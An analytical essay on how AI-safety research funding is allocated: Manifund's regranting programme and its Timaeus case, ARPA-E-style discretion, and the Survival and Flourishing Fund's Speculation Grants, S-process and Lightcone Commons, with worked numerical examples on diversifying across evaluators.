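| Asterisk fellowship | Supports people who blog about AI | $70,000 | 2 |

These eight received more than half of the money, and most of them are not alignment agendas. A donor who wanted to hedge between interpretability, control and agent foundations would instead have funded a film and a good deal of strategy research. Some of the smaller grants come closer to that hedge, such as Larsen's $40,000 for a project on standalone world-models and Gavin Leech's $25,000 for PIBBSS.

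At least 57% of the money went to projects that two or more of the 13 regrantors supported, so the grants overlapped more than donors might expect from 13 people deciding alone. Some of the extra backers added only a few thousand dollars, and several people can have good reasons to support the same project. But the regrantors could read one another's comments, and all five grants to Forethought came in the same month. Neel Nanda, who gave the most, had asked Forethought to apply.

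In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, a review published by Manifund, Richardson (2025) picked three of its earlier grants that he liked and three that he thought suited the programme less well, and described his views as low-confidence. He liked the grants to Timaeus, $37,000 for ChinaTalk (a newsletter and podcast), and $9,000 for the 2024 edition of the *Shallow review* of AI safety research. ChinaTalk had been running on $35,000 a year. Its audience roughly doubled after the first grant, and it covered the Chinese AI company DeepSeek before most Western media noticed it. The *Shallow review* grant led Open Philanthropy to add $5,000 and other donors $12,000, though Nanda, one of the two regrantors who had funded it, was less sure that it had been a particularly good grant.

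The three poorer fits were much larger:

- Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to Epoch AI, an established research group, for a new benchmark. The proposal was confidential, so other funders could learn little from it, and Richardson worried that the benchmark might help companies make models more capable.
- Dan Hendrycks gave $250,000 to a publication that his own organisation, the Center for AI Safety, was starting. Richardson thought that donors who wanted to support Hendrycks's work could simply have given to the centre. Hendrycks disputed the grant's inclusion because the publication was only a couple of weeks old.
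- Adam Gleave gave $100,000 to SaferAI, a French group that rates companies' risk management. Richardson feared that it was growing faster than its inexperienced leaders could manage. Gleave stood by the grant, partly because SaferAI could not take money from Open Philanthropy.

These three grants totalled $550,000, about 18% of what Manifund's regrantors had given before the 2025 budgets. The three favourites totalled $189,000. Manifund's co-founder Austin Chen noted that the poorer fits were mostly large grants by a single, very busy regrantor to an organisation that already had plenty of money.

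Chen also stressed that these were not necessarily bad grants. Richardson's main complaint was that regrantors funded projects other funders could have supported, so the review is much better evidence of whether regranting reaches neglected projects than of whether regrantors judge research well. None of the six cases involves a regrantor backing a research agenda that turned out to be mistaken. Some of the 201 projects must have pursued ideas that didn't work, and a donor would learn more from an account of those than from three more successes.

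Separate budgets also created a problem that Chen calls a "regrantor game of chicken". Several regrantors thought Timaeus and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for scheming, were obviously good, but each had a reason to let someone else pay and save their own budget for other things. This problem gets worse as more regrantors agree. In Apollo's case, Manifund had to coordinate a grant between three regrantors.

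The selection of regrantors has also drawn criticism. In comments on Manifund's 2023 launch post, someone objected that it had given a $50,000 budget to Rachel Weinberg, the engineer building its site, because she was married to Chen. Chen replied that the two of them had budgets mainly to test the site in real use. Weinberg agreed that it looked bad and wrote that nobody would have hired her as a grantmaker in another context. A host that can pick anyone may find unusual people a foundation would overlook, but it is also likely to pick people it already knows.

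### The $7.6 million stake in Timaeus

Manifund's strongest case for regranting is its 2023 funding of Timaeus. Jesse Hoogland and his colleagues proposed to work on developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms inside a neural network during training, and especially of sudden changes called phase transitions. Four regrantors gave about $143,000. In 2026 Timaeus merged into Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving.

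Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) asks what the early grants would be worth if Timaeus had been a startup:

1. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023 from all its donors.
2. About half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus, but Manifund cautiously credits Timaeus with 20% of the $160 million, or $32 million.
3. $32 million is 53 times $599,700.
4. At that rate, the regrantors' $143,000 has grown to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund counts as its whole regranting budget to date.

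Manifund acknowledges that the 20% is a judgment. If the right share were below about 14%, the stake would no longer cover the budget. Also, only $108 million of the $160 million is a base grant, according to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power Resolution needs. If only the base grant is counted, the stake falls to about $5.2 million, just enough to cover the budget.

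The calculation also assumes that Timaeus sold the same fraction of its imaginary shares every year, but leaves out how each sale would dilute the earlier investors. If Timaeus had sold 20% of itself in each of the three later years, the 2023 investors would have kept only about half of their original percentage, and the stake would be worth $3.9 million.

A more basic difficulty is that a grant is a cost. An investor who values a startup at $160 million expects it to earn at least that much, whereas Coefficient's grant shows how much one funder was willing to spend on research Resolution had not yet done. Coefficient was also giving far more by 2026 than in 2023, so any organisation it still favoured could expect larger grants, whatever that organisation's research had achieved.

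The example was also chosen after its success. Suppose regrantors had no skill, and one fundable project in a hundred eventually became part of an organisation that received a very large grant. If they picked 201 projects at random, they would have an 87% chance of at least one such success. If the frequency were one in a thousand, the chance would be 18%, and Timaeus would be better evidence of good judgment. Nobody has worked out the actual frequency. Manifund's proposals are public, so someone could check how the projects that regrantors declined have fared, or whether the regrantors with the best early records also chose better later.

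Manifund (2026) argues that because a few grants produce most of the value, a few successes can justify a whole programme. That is right in principle, and a long list of failed small grants wouldn't refute it. The six top successes Manifund lists cost about $740,000 in all, and for some of them there is evidence of success besides later funding. A $190,000 grant paid for a set of questions that became the standard test of whether a model has unlearned hazardous knowledge. Neuronpedia got its first funding, $2,500, and has since built interpretability tools that DeepMind and Anthropic use. The fact that other people found this work useful is better evidence of its value than the size of the next grant.

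In Timaeus's case, it is hard to see what regranting achieved that other methods would not have. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which decides by panel, also chose Timaeus later that year and gave it $455,000, three times as much as the regrantors had. By Manifund's arithmetic, SFF's stake is now worth about $24 million. According to the original Manifund proposal, a similar application to SFF was already pending. Richardson thinks Timaeus would probably have got its other funding anyway, and Hoogland says the early money let the team start months sooner. Those months may be worth a lot when AI is advancing this quickly, but they don't show that regranting found a grantee the panel would have missed.

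The four regrantors did not judge independently either. Hubinger had mentored Hoogland at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers that Ryan Kidd, another of the four, helped run. Manifund wrote in 2026 that Weinberg and Kidd added money because of Hubinger's funding and endorsement. Its 2023 update gives a slightly different account, in which Weinberg was already enthusiastic and offered to match 10% of what others gave, and Hubinger took her up on it. In both accounts, the regrantors influenced each other. Manifund also says their published reasons helped as evidence when Timaeus applied to larger funders, and Hoogland is fairly sure they helped with SFF. If so, SFF's approval was not independent of theirs.

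Coefficient did have its own knowledge of Timaeus by 2026, having given it $3.5 million the year before. But measuring success by Coefficient's approval works against diversification, because a regrantor who correctly backed an agenda that Coefficient misjudged would score zero. If Manifund gave bigger budgets to the regrantors with the best "returns", as it suggests donors should, it would reward any bias they shared with Coefficient as well as good judgment, and its regrantors would gradually resemble Coefficient's staff more.

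There is a little evidence about the research itself, which is a better test. In the 2023 proposal, the team promised to find out within six months whether the approach was viable, and expected it to yield concrete new alignment techniques within two years. Richardson believes the team has shown that the approach is viable, though he says he is not well placed to judge the agenda. Timaeus' *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* (2026) describes a later project for which the team asked Manifund's donors for $670,000 and received $80,680. Of the four planned studies, one led to a position paper and continuing work, and some ideas from another went into a paper that a different funder paid for. The third was meant to produce a detector for hidden backdoors in models, which the team never built, though other researchers succeeded with a closely related method. The team did not attempt the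 fourth. This is a respectable result for about an eighth of the requested money, but it doesn't come close to showing whether developmental interpretability will help to align more capable systems.

### Programme directors and golden tickets

Government agencies have let individuals choose research projects for much longer. The US agency ARPA-E, which funds new energy technology, has outside experts review proposals but lets its programme directors depart from the reviewers' scores. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) uses the agency's internal records to compare the projects the directors chose with those that ordinary peer review would have chosen. The directors preferred proposals on which the reviewers disagreed, especially those that at least one reviewer rated highly. As a result, ARPA-E funded more uncertain and more creative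 ideas.

A funder worried about averaging would hope for this pattern. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's averaging rule can reject a proposal that one manager loves, whereas an ARPA-E director could choose it. But a more creative set of projects is not necessarily more successful. A single director also chooses projects across a whole programme, so any bias in the director's framing affects every project in it.

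The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that studies science policy, recommends giving programme officers this kind of power. It cites the US National Science Foundation, which used fast grants to respond to COVID-19 sooner than the National Institutes of Health did. That example is stronger evidence that individuals decide quickly than that they choose well. IFP also suggests that agencies try "golden tickets", which let one reviewer get a proposal funded even if the rest of the panel is unconvinced. There seems to be no published trial yet showing whether projects chosen this way turn out better or worse.

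The earlier model roughly shows when a golden ticket should help. Suppose one reviewer scores a proposal +3 and four others give it an average of 0. If all five belong to the circle in the five-adviser example, the best estimate of the proposal's log value is 0.35. If the enthusiast makes errors of the same size but doesn't share the circle's bias, the estimate rises to 0.67. Both are well below the 1.18 for a proposal that all five members of the circle score +2. But if the enthusiast also knows the work so well that their error variance is only 0.25, compared with the usual 1.5, the estimate is 1.9 and the enthusiast's proposal is the better choice.

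So one person's enthusiasm is worth following mainly when it comes from knowledge that the others lack. Hubinger, for example, gained such knowledge of Hoogland's ability by mentoring him for months. It is less clear who could have a similar advantage in judging whether an agenda addresses the real problem.

A reviewer has no reason to use a golden ticket on a proposal that the panel will fund anyway, so the tickets go to proposals that only a minority supports. Regrantors can spend their whole budgets on projects that everyone likes, and at Manifund much of the money has gone that way. To get the same effect in regranting, a host could reserve part of each budget for projects that a large funder has turned down, after screening out any that the funder rejected as harmful.

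Supporters of decentralised funding in other fields also count later funding as success. IFP's *Lab-Directed R&D at the National Labs* (2025) describes a scheme in which US national laboratories choose some of their own projects, and praises it for producing early results that lead to funding from the Department of Energy. It also cites early work that led to a Nobel Prize-winning discovery. That is a much better sign of scientific value than a second grant, although this example too was chosen afterwards.

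### Speculation Grants

SFF runs the largest current regranting scheme in AI safety. About 40 people, called Speculators, each have a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. The budgets total about $20 million, up from $4 million when the scheme began, and Jaan Tallinn provides the money. The 18 Speculators who have agreed to publish their names include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, but also the philosopher Seth Lazar and the machine learning researcher David Krueger. SFF's early *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* warned that the grants might not fit the fund's long-term vision, because individuals rather than a committee choose them.

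Any Speculator can approve a grant, in principle within a week of the application. The fund's evaluators then consider the applicant in the next round of the S-process and recommend a total. SFF subtracts the Speculation Grant from that total and pays the rest. Suppose an applicant has already received $50,000. If the evaluators recommend $200,000, it gets another $150,000. If they recommend $20,000, it gets nothing more but keeps the $50,000. So a Speculation Grant changes how much an applicant receives only when the Speculator gave more than the evaluators recommend. Otherwise, the applicant just gets money sooner.

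The evaluators' opinion also determines the Speculator's next budget. SFF measures each grant's value in "first dollars", meaning relative to the most valuable dollar that Tallinn gives in the round. The Speculator then gets back

value of the grant in first dollars × (total sum for refilling budgets / total value of all the Speculation Grants)

Tallinn chooses the total sum. In SFF's example, a Speculator called Alice starts with $200,000 and grants $50,000. The evaluators value the grant at 33,000 first dollars, and Tallinn's sum is three times the value of all the grants, so Alice gets back $99,000 and has $249,000 to spend. If the evaluators had valued the grant at 10,000, she would have got back $30,000, and her budget would have shrunk to $180,000. Speculators who also serve as evaluators have no say in valuing their own grants.

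This test is clearer and faster than Manifund's and covers every grant instead of a few chosen successes, but it measures whether a Speculator can predict SFF's evaluators. SFF says that Alice can best increase her budget by making grants that the next round will value highly, though she is free to support things that it probably won't. She can make four $50,000 grants that the evaluators consider worthless before her money runs out. Over several rounds, influence shifts from dissenters to people who share the evaluators' framing, even when the dissenters are right. Giving every reviewer a new golden ticket each round would not have this effect.

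A Speculation Grant also guarantees an applicant a place in the next S-process round, which may help unpopular agendas more than the money does. Other applicants have no such guarantee, and over 95% of the applications that SFF evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant. If all 40 Speculators read an unusual proposal and each had an independent 3% chance of backing it, there would be a 70% chance that at least one did, and the evaluators would then have to consider it.

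Lightcone Commons has a similar arrangement. Its "direct grantors" can make immediate grants on their own, and they are repaid from the first money the next round allocates to the same project. A commenter on Manifund's post about Timaeus wanted to extend the idea to the whole field, so that if a large funder later supports a project, part of its grant repays the small funder who supported it first. This would end the game of chicken, because backing an obvious winner would cost an early funder nothing in the long run. It would also give small funders the strongest reason to support projects they expect Coefficient Giving to like, because they would bear the full cost of supporting any others.

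## The S-process, which combines evaluators without forcing agreement

Regrantors with separate budgets can each back a project nobody else likes, but they may pay for the same thing twice or each wait for someone else to pay. The S-process keeps the separate budgets but makes each person's grants depend on what the others have already given. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) designed it to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over those that every evaluator is excited about, and warns that the results don't represent the group's average opinion.

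### How the program divides the money

The S stands for simulation, because the program lets people see where the money would go under different assumptions before anyone commits to a grant. A round works like this:

1. Each evaluator draws a marginal value function for each applicant. This is a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do once the applicant has received a given amount.
2. The funder draws similar curves for the evaluators, showing how much good it would do to let each of them direct another dollar. A funder can trust one evaluator most and still want to hear from a second once the first has used up her best ideas.
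3. The program gives out the money in turns. As Zvi Mowshowitz describes it, everyone keeps giving to whichever applicant has the highest remaining value on their own curves. Each gift moves that applicant further along everybody's curves, so the others become less likely to add to it.
4. The evaluators discuss the applicants, and they and the funder revise their curves. In 2025 the funder, Jaan Tallinn, could also adjust the final amounts himself.

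### Two evaluators and three applicants

Suppose a funder lets Ruth and Omar direct $300,000 each. Three teams have asked for $300,000 each, one for interpretability, one for control and one for agent foundations. Ruth considers agent foundations worthless and Omar considers it the best of the three. These are the values they put on each successive $100,000:

| | First $100,000 | Second | Third |
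|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth: interpretability | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Ruth: control | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Ruth: agent foundations | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Omar: interpretability | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Omar: control | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Omar: agent foundations | 10 | 8 | 7 |

On each of their first two turns, Ruth gives $100,000 to interpretability and Omar gives $100,000 to agent foundations. On the third turn, Ruth values further interpretability funding at only 4, so she chooses control, while Omar completes the agent foundations request.

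A committee that averaged the two evaluators' scores for whole requests would rank agent foundations last, narrowly behind control. If it funded the best two requests in full, agent foundations would get nothing. If it instead averaged the evaluators' curves and gave each $100,000 to the team with the highest average value at that point, each team would get $200,000. So most of agent foundations' gain over the first method comes from dividing the requests into smaller pieces, and only the last $100,000 comes from letting Omar decide alone.

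The last three columns of the next table show the total value of the grants by Ruth's numbers, by Omar's, and by the average of the two.

| Rule | Interpretability | Control | Agent foundations | If Ruth is right | If Omar is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund the best two requests | $300,000 | $300,000 | $0 | 33 | 23 | 28 |
| Average the curves | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | 27 | 37 | 32 |
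| Take turns | $200,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 | 23 | 39 | 31 |

If Ruth and Omar are equally likely to be right, averaging the curves does slightly more good than taking turns. This is always true when evaluators report honestly and the funder wants the highest expected value, because the average curve is then the funder's best estimate. So the funder would need some other reason to have them take turns.

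One advantage of turn-taking is that it never compares Ruth's numbers with Omar's. If Ruth multiplied all of hers by ten, her choices would stay the same, but a plain average of the curves would then give agent foundations nothing. Omar may also be enthusiastic because he knows something Ruth doesn't, in which case averaging loses part of what he knows. And some funders want evaluators with different values to each have a say, regardless of who is right about the facts.

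Turn-taking also has a weakness, because an evaluator can hide their interest in a popular project, let others pay for it, and save their own money for projects only they like. Mowshowitz says people can game the system a little, but not without making it obvious. He says SFF is unusually good at shutting out those who try.

### Putting some of the averaging back

SFF uses both methods. In 2025 it added a simulated evaluator, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, to its twelve human ones. Its curves were an average of everyone's, weighted to give each person equal influence, which should prevent someone like Ruth from gaining extra influence by using bigger numbers. The simulated evaluator allocated $3.58 million, about a tenth of the round.

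The Synthetic Mean helps applicants that many evaluators like but few strongly favour. FAR.AI received $63,000 from the Main Track's six evaluators, $10,000 from the Freedom Track's three, $170,000 from the Fairness Track's three and $676,000 from the Synthetic Mean. FAR.AI resembles the control team in the example, which Omar valued as highly as Ruth did but never funded. The Synthetic Mean's next two largest recipients were the Centre for the Governance of AI, with $431,000, and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, with $402,000. The Synthetic Mean gave nothing to the four organisations that received the most from the Freedom Track.

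Conversation between evaluators can also bring averaging back, and SFF cannot control how much. Evaluators adjust their curves as they talk, and panels that discuss proposals tend to agree more afterwards without becoming more reliable. If a meeting moved Ruth and Omar to the average of their views, they would take their turns with identical curves and give each team $200,000. Their separate budgets would then make no difference, because the S-process protects only the disagreements that survive discussion.

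Discussion should resolve some disagreements, such as those that come from misreading a budget. SFF could measure how much evaluators change their inputs after discussion, because the program uses both the initial and final versions, and evaluators are free to publish their own. Comparing the two versions would show whether evaluators with unusual views tend to give way, though not whether they were right to.

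### How much the 2025 panels agreed

SFF recommended $34.33 million in 2025 and published how much of each grant came from each track. Evaluators often supported applications outside their own track, so the tracks were less distinct than their names suggest and can be treated roughly as three panels that considered the same applicants.

In one of the largest differences between the two tracks, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) received $46,000 from the Main Track and $1,561,000 from the Freedom Track. The Main Track's four largest grants went to the AI Futures Project, SecureDNA, Lightcone Infrastructure and the AI Policy Institute, none of which was among the Freedom Track's top four recipients.

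One measure of agreement across the whole table converts each track's grants into shares of that track's total, takes the smaller of two tracks' shares for each applicant, and adds these up. Scores range from 0%, for two tracks with no recipients in common, to 100%, for two that divided their money identically.

| Pair of tracks | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Main and Freedom | 32% |
| Main and Fairness | 10% |
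| Freedom and Fairness | 7% |

Even the highest figure is about what chance would produce. Randomly shuffling the Freedom Track's grants among the 88 recommended applications would give an average overlap of 31% with the Main Track. Among these applications, the amount one track gave is almost no help in predicting the amount the other gave.

This comparison makes the tracks look more divided than they were, because it leaves out every applicant that both rejected. If there were another 88 of those, chance alone would produce an overlap of only about 15%, and the actual 32% would indicate real agreement. Science reviewers, too, agree more about weak proposals than about strong ones.

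Turn-taking exaggerates the disagreement further. Ruth and Omar have zero overlap because neither gave to a team the other supported, even though they valued control's first $100,000 equally. If each had divided the whole $600,000 alone, Ruth would have split it equally between interpretability and control, and Omar would have given $300,000 to agent foundations, $200,000 to control and $100,000 to interpretability. Their overlap would have been 50%.

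MIRI may have rated poorly in the Main Track and the Synthetic Mean, or it may have rated well but already had its needs met by the Freedom Track. The published amounts don't show which is true, but the evaluators' curves could, because they show how much each person valued the first dollar given to MIRI.

Evaluators can publicly disendorse a recommendation, and at least two did so for a $667,000 grant to the company Ovelle Bio. The Main Track provided $559,000 of that and the Synthetic Mean the rest. One other grant, of $30,000, drew a public objection. So an evaluator's opposition doesn't stop a grant, as the S-process's designers intended, but evaluators very rarely opposed one publicly.

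Little of this money hedged between alignment agendas. SFF supports forecasting, biosecurity, policy and journalism as well as alignment research, and much of the variation between tracks concerns which of these causes matters most. Some money reached less fashionable alignment work. The Agent Foundations Field Network, for example, received $244,000 through two applications, two-thirds of it from the Freedom Track.

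SFF made some of the most lopsided grants partly conditional on matching donations. It promised $1,392,000 of the money for MIRI, and $994,000 of the $1,014,000 for PIBBSS, only if other donors gave the same amount. A project that one track favoured heavily therefore still had to persuade donors outside SFF. This is a useful check if those donors think differently from SFF's evaluators, but a group with loyal supporters can pass it whatever the quality of its work.

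### Where the next dollars would have gone

The evaluators draw whole curves, so SFF can calculate without another meeting how a larger budget would be spent. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) reran the program with an extra $5 million and an extra $15 million. It had to extrapolate for the last $10 million because Tallinn's curves for the evaluators did not extend that far.

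MIRI would have received just $30,000 of the extra $5 million and $160,000 of the extra $15 million. METR, which tests what AI systems can do, would have received $1.21 million of the extra $15 million, more than twice its original $548,000. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which was not among the original 88 recommendations, would have received $360,000 of the extra $5 million. As the budget grows, some evaluators' favourites receive as much as those evaluators want to give them, and further money goes to other applicants.

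A small donor can use such a list to avoid giving to whichever group is most popular because, unlike an ordinary ranking, it shows whether the top group still needs money. But the list still depends on the same twelve people's judgment, so following it doesn't protect a donor from mistakes those people share.

### How three evaluators came to direct half the money

The S-process lets the funder decide how much each evaluator's judgment counts, and Tallinn has used that power freely. SFF published estimates for each track before the 2025 round, but they were not limits.

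| 2025 | Evaluators | Estimate | Recommended | Share of the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6 | $6–12M | $14.97M | 44% |
| Freedom Track | 3 | $2–4M | $13.99M | 41% |
| Fairness Track | 3 | $2–4M | $1.80M | 5% |
| Synthetic Mean | simulated | none | $3.58M | 10% |

In 2026 Dustin Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second funder, and the main round recommended $63.13 million. The Freedom Track allocated $31.22 million, about half of the total. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had again planned for three Freedom evaluators and estimated that they would direct $2–4 million. With three evaluators, the track's allocation averages more than $10 million each.

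The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) normally exceeds its funding estimates. According to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, the general rounds from late 2022 to 2024 all exceeded the upper end of their estimates, as did the 2025 round. A second funder explains part of the growth in 2026. But neither fact explains why the Freedom Track grew so much more than the others. At the midpoints of the 2026 estimates, it would have received about a seventh of the money.

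The funders may have had good reasons. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists two of the three 2025 Freedom evaluators as serving on that track the year before, so Tallinn already knew something of their judgment. He may also have liked the projects they chose. A funder who raises an evaluator's share for that reason is partly choosing the projects himself, so his own framing affects the result even though twelve other people drew the curves.

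Having twelve evaluators does not guarantee much diversification. A funder who worries about misjudging the evaluators could fix part of the budget in advance, for example by promising each one at least 4% of the total. With twelve evaluators, that would leave 52% for the funder to divide according to how much it trusts each of them. In 2025, this rule would have given the Fairness Track at least $4.1 million instead of $1.8 million. Whether that would have been an improvement depends on how good the track's additional grants would have been.

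### Grants that the operators did not carry out

A system in which one enthusiastic evaluator is enough to get a grant recommended is exposed to the unilateralist's curse. In 2026 SFF's operators did not facilitate some of the grants the round recommended, and they sought non-binding opinions on contested grants from the outside panel that includes FAR.AI. These steps add a final check to a process in which evaluators can otherwise object to a grant but not veto it.

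This check can be valuable if it concerns harm, but a panel that also turned down projects for being odd or unpromising would bring back the consensus that the S-process is meant to avoid. Panel members that have received SFF grants may also be reluctant to offend SFF's funders or evaluators.

Under the 2025 rules, funders kept the right to make grants that the process had not endorsed, so a donor could still directly fund a project the operators had refused. The donor would then take sole responsibility for it, which may be sensible for a project that many informed people oppose.

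### Nine minutes per application

Evaluators can contribute independent judgment only if they have time to form it. Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 evaluators had over 200 applications to consider after a first screening and were supposed to spend about 30 hours on the round, or about nine minutes per application. He has consistently spent longer, sometimes several times as long, and he already knew many of the applicants. Even so, he felt short of time and thought the process was "clearly breaking down".

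Hurried evaluators make noisier judgments, and turn-taking is sensitive to noise because it directs money to each person's favourites. In the model with five advisers, each person's independent noise had a variance of 1. If twelve such people score a project of exactly average value, the most enthusiastic will typically overrate it by about 1.6 on the logarithmic scale, which makes it look about five times as good as it is. Evaluators can guard against this by drawing flatter curves for projects they have only skimmed. The Synthetic Mean also helps, but it controls only a small part of the money.

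Evaluators may use AI to save time. Mowshowitz found the AI tools in the 2026 round very helpful, and one of them suggests improvements to evaluators' notes. But if all evaluators rely on the same model to summarise applications, its errors will bias them all in the same way.

### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Infrastructure, which helped build SFF's software, launched Lightcone Commons in July 2026 to offer the method to many funders. Each evaluator submits a funding order, a list of projects with the point at which funding should move from each project to the next. Funders can fund projects directly, bring their own evaluators, or write a funding order for the platform's evaluators. They see the applications and almost all the evaluations before committing money.

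The platform has an explicit rule for dividing the cost of shared projects. Suppose two funders with equal budgets like the same project, and the first would give up to $100,000 and the second up to $150,000. *Lightcone Commons* explains that they split the first $100,000 equally and the second funder pays the other $50,000. If one funder's budget were three times the other's, that funder would pay $75,000 of the shared $100,000. Neither gains by waiting for the other to pay first, and the payments show where they agree, which can be hard to see when funders take turns.

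Oliver Habryka, who runs the platform, changed several other parts of SFF's method:

- Evaluators no longer have to look at every application or attend meetings, and can stay within subjects they know.
- There are no separate tracks and no special treatment for matching pledges.
- Evaluators receive 2% of the money that funders direct through them, and the platform takes another 3%.
- Rounds take place every three months, and evaluators keep their funding orders from one round to the next.

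Letting evaluators specialise should reduce noise but could leave unusual proposals unread, though SFF, at least in the past, assigned every application to someone. Optional meetings should help evaluators stay independent. The platform partly works against this by showing everyone's funding orders to the other evaluators by default, and Habryka expects funders to trust people less if they never join discussions.

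An evaluator who attracts $2 million earns a $40,000 fee, which may persuade good people to do the work properly. But the fee also rewards evaluators for appealing to funders. An evaluator with an unpopular view of alignment can still earn a large fee if a single rich donor shares it, but has a financial reason to tone it down if none does.

Lightcone Commons lets no one block another person's grant. It may decline to handle a payment, but the funder can then send the money directly. This suits a group of people with different framings when a project can only waste money. But if a project could do harm, any funder can still go ahead after everyone else has said no, and the only protection is that the others had a chance to explain why.

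More funders do not necessarily bring more independent judgment. Tallinn and Moskovitz were among the largest funders in the first round, and the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund planned to contribute about $2 million each. A project that fails under the AI Risk Mitigation Fund's averaging rule could still find a supporter on the platform. Smaller pools are also joining, such as the Epistemics Fund, which is sponsored by the nonprofit Ought. Its applicants also enter the main round, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*.

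Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15–25 million. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* notes that by November the participants had settled the round's grants and the platform had published a report on them. The grantees have had only weeks to use the money, so it is too early to judge the choices by their results.

### Comparing the S-process with a committee

SFF has used the S-process since 2019, but nobody has compared a round's grants with those a conventional committee would have chosen from the same applications. The published grants are good evidence that the method funds projects on which evaluators differ, but not that those projects turn out better than the ones a committee would have chosen.

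In late 2023 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) came close to running a useful experiment. It held a round at the same time as Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme with similar applicants and funders but different evaluators, according to SFF's announcement of the results. Comparing the two groups' curves would show how much the choice of evaluators matters. Comparing only the final grants would show less, because SFF merged the two sets of recommendations where they overlapped. Both programmes also used similar methods, so neither can serve as a proxy for a committee.

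SFF could make the missing comparison from its own records. It has already rerun the 2025 curves with larger budgets, and it could rerun the curves from older rounds under other rules, such as averaging them all or funding only applicants that most evaluators supported. Each rule would produce a list of grants, and people who don't know which rule favoured which project could then assess how the projects turned out. The most informative projects would be those that received money only because one evaluator insisted.

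In such a test, SFF would know much less about projects that only the committee would have funded, since some of them never got the money. The assessors would also need to come from outside SFF's circle, or they might share its evaluators' opinion of what counts as success. But the early rounds are now several years old, and looking up what became of their grants would cost very little compared with the $63 million SFF recommended in its latest main round.
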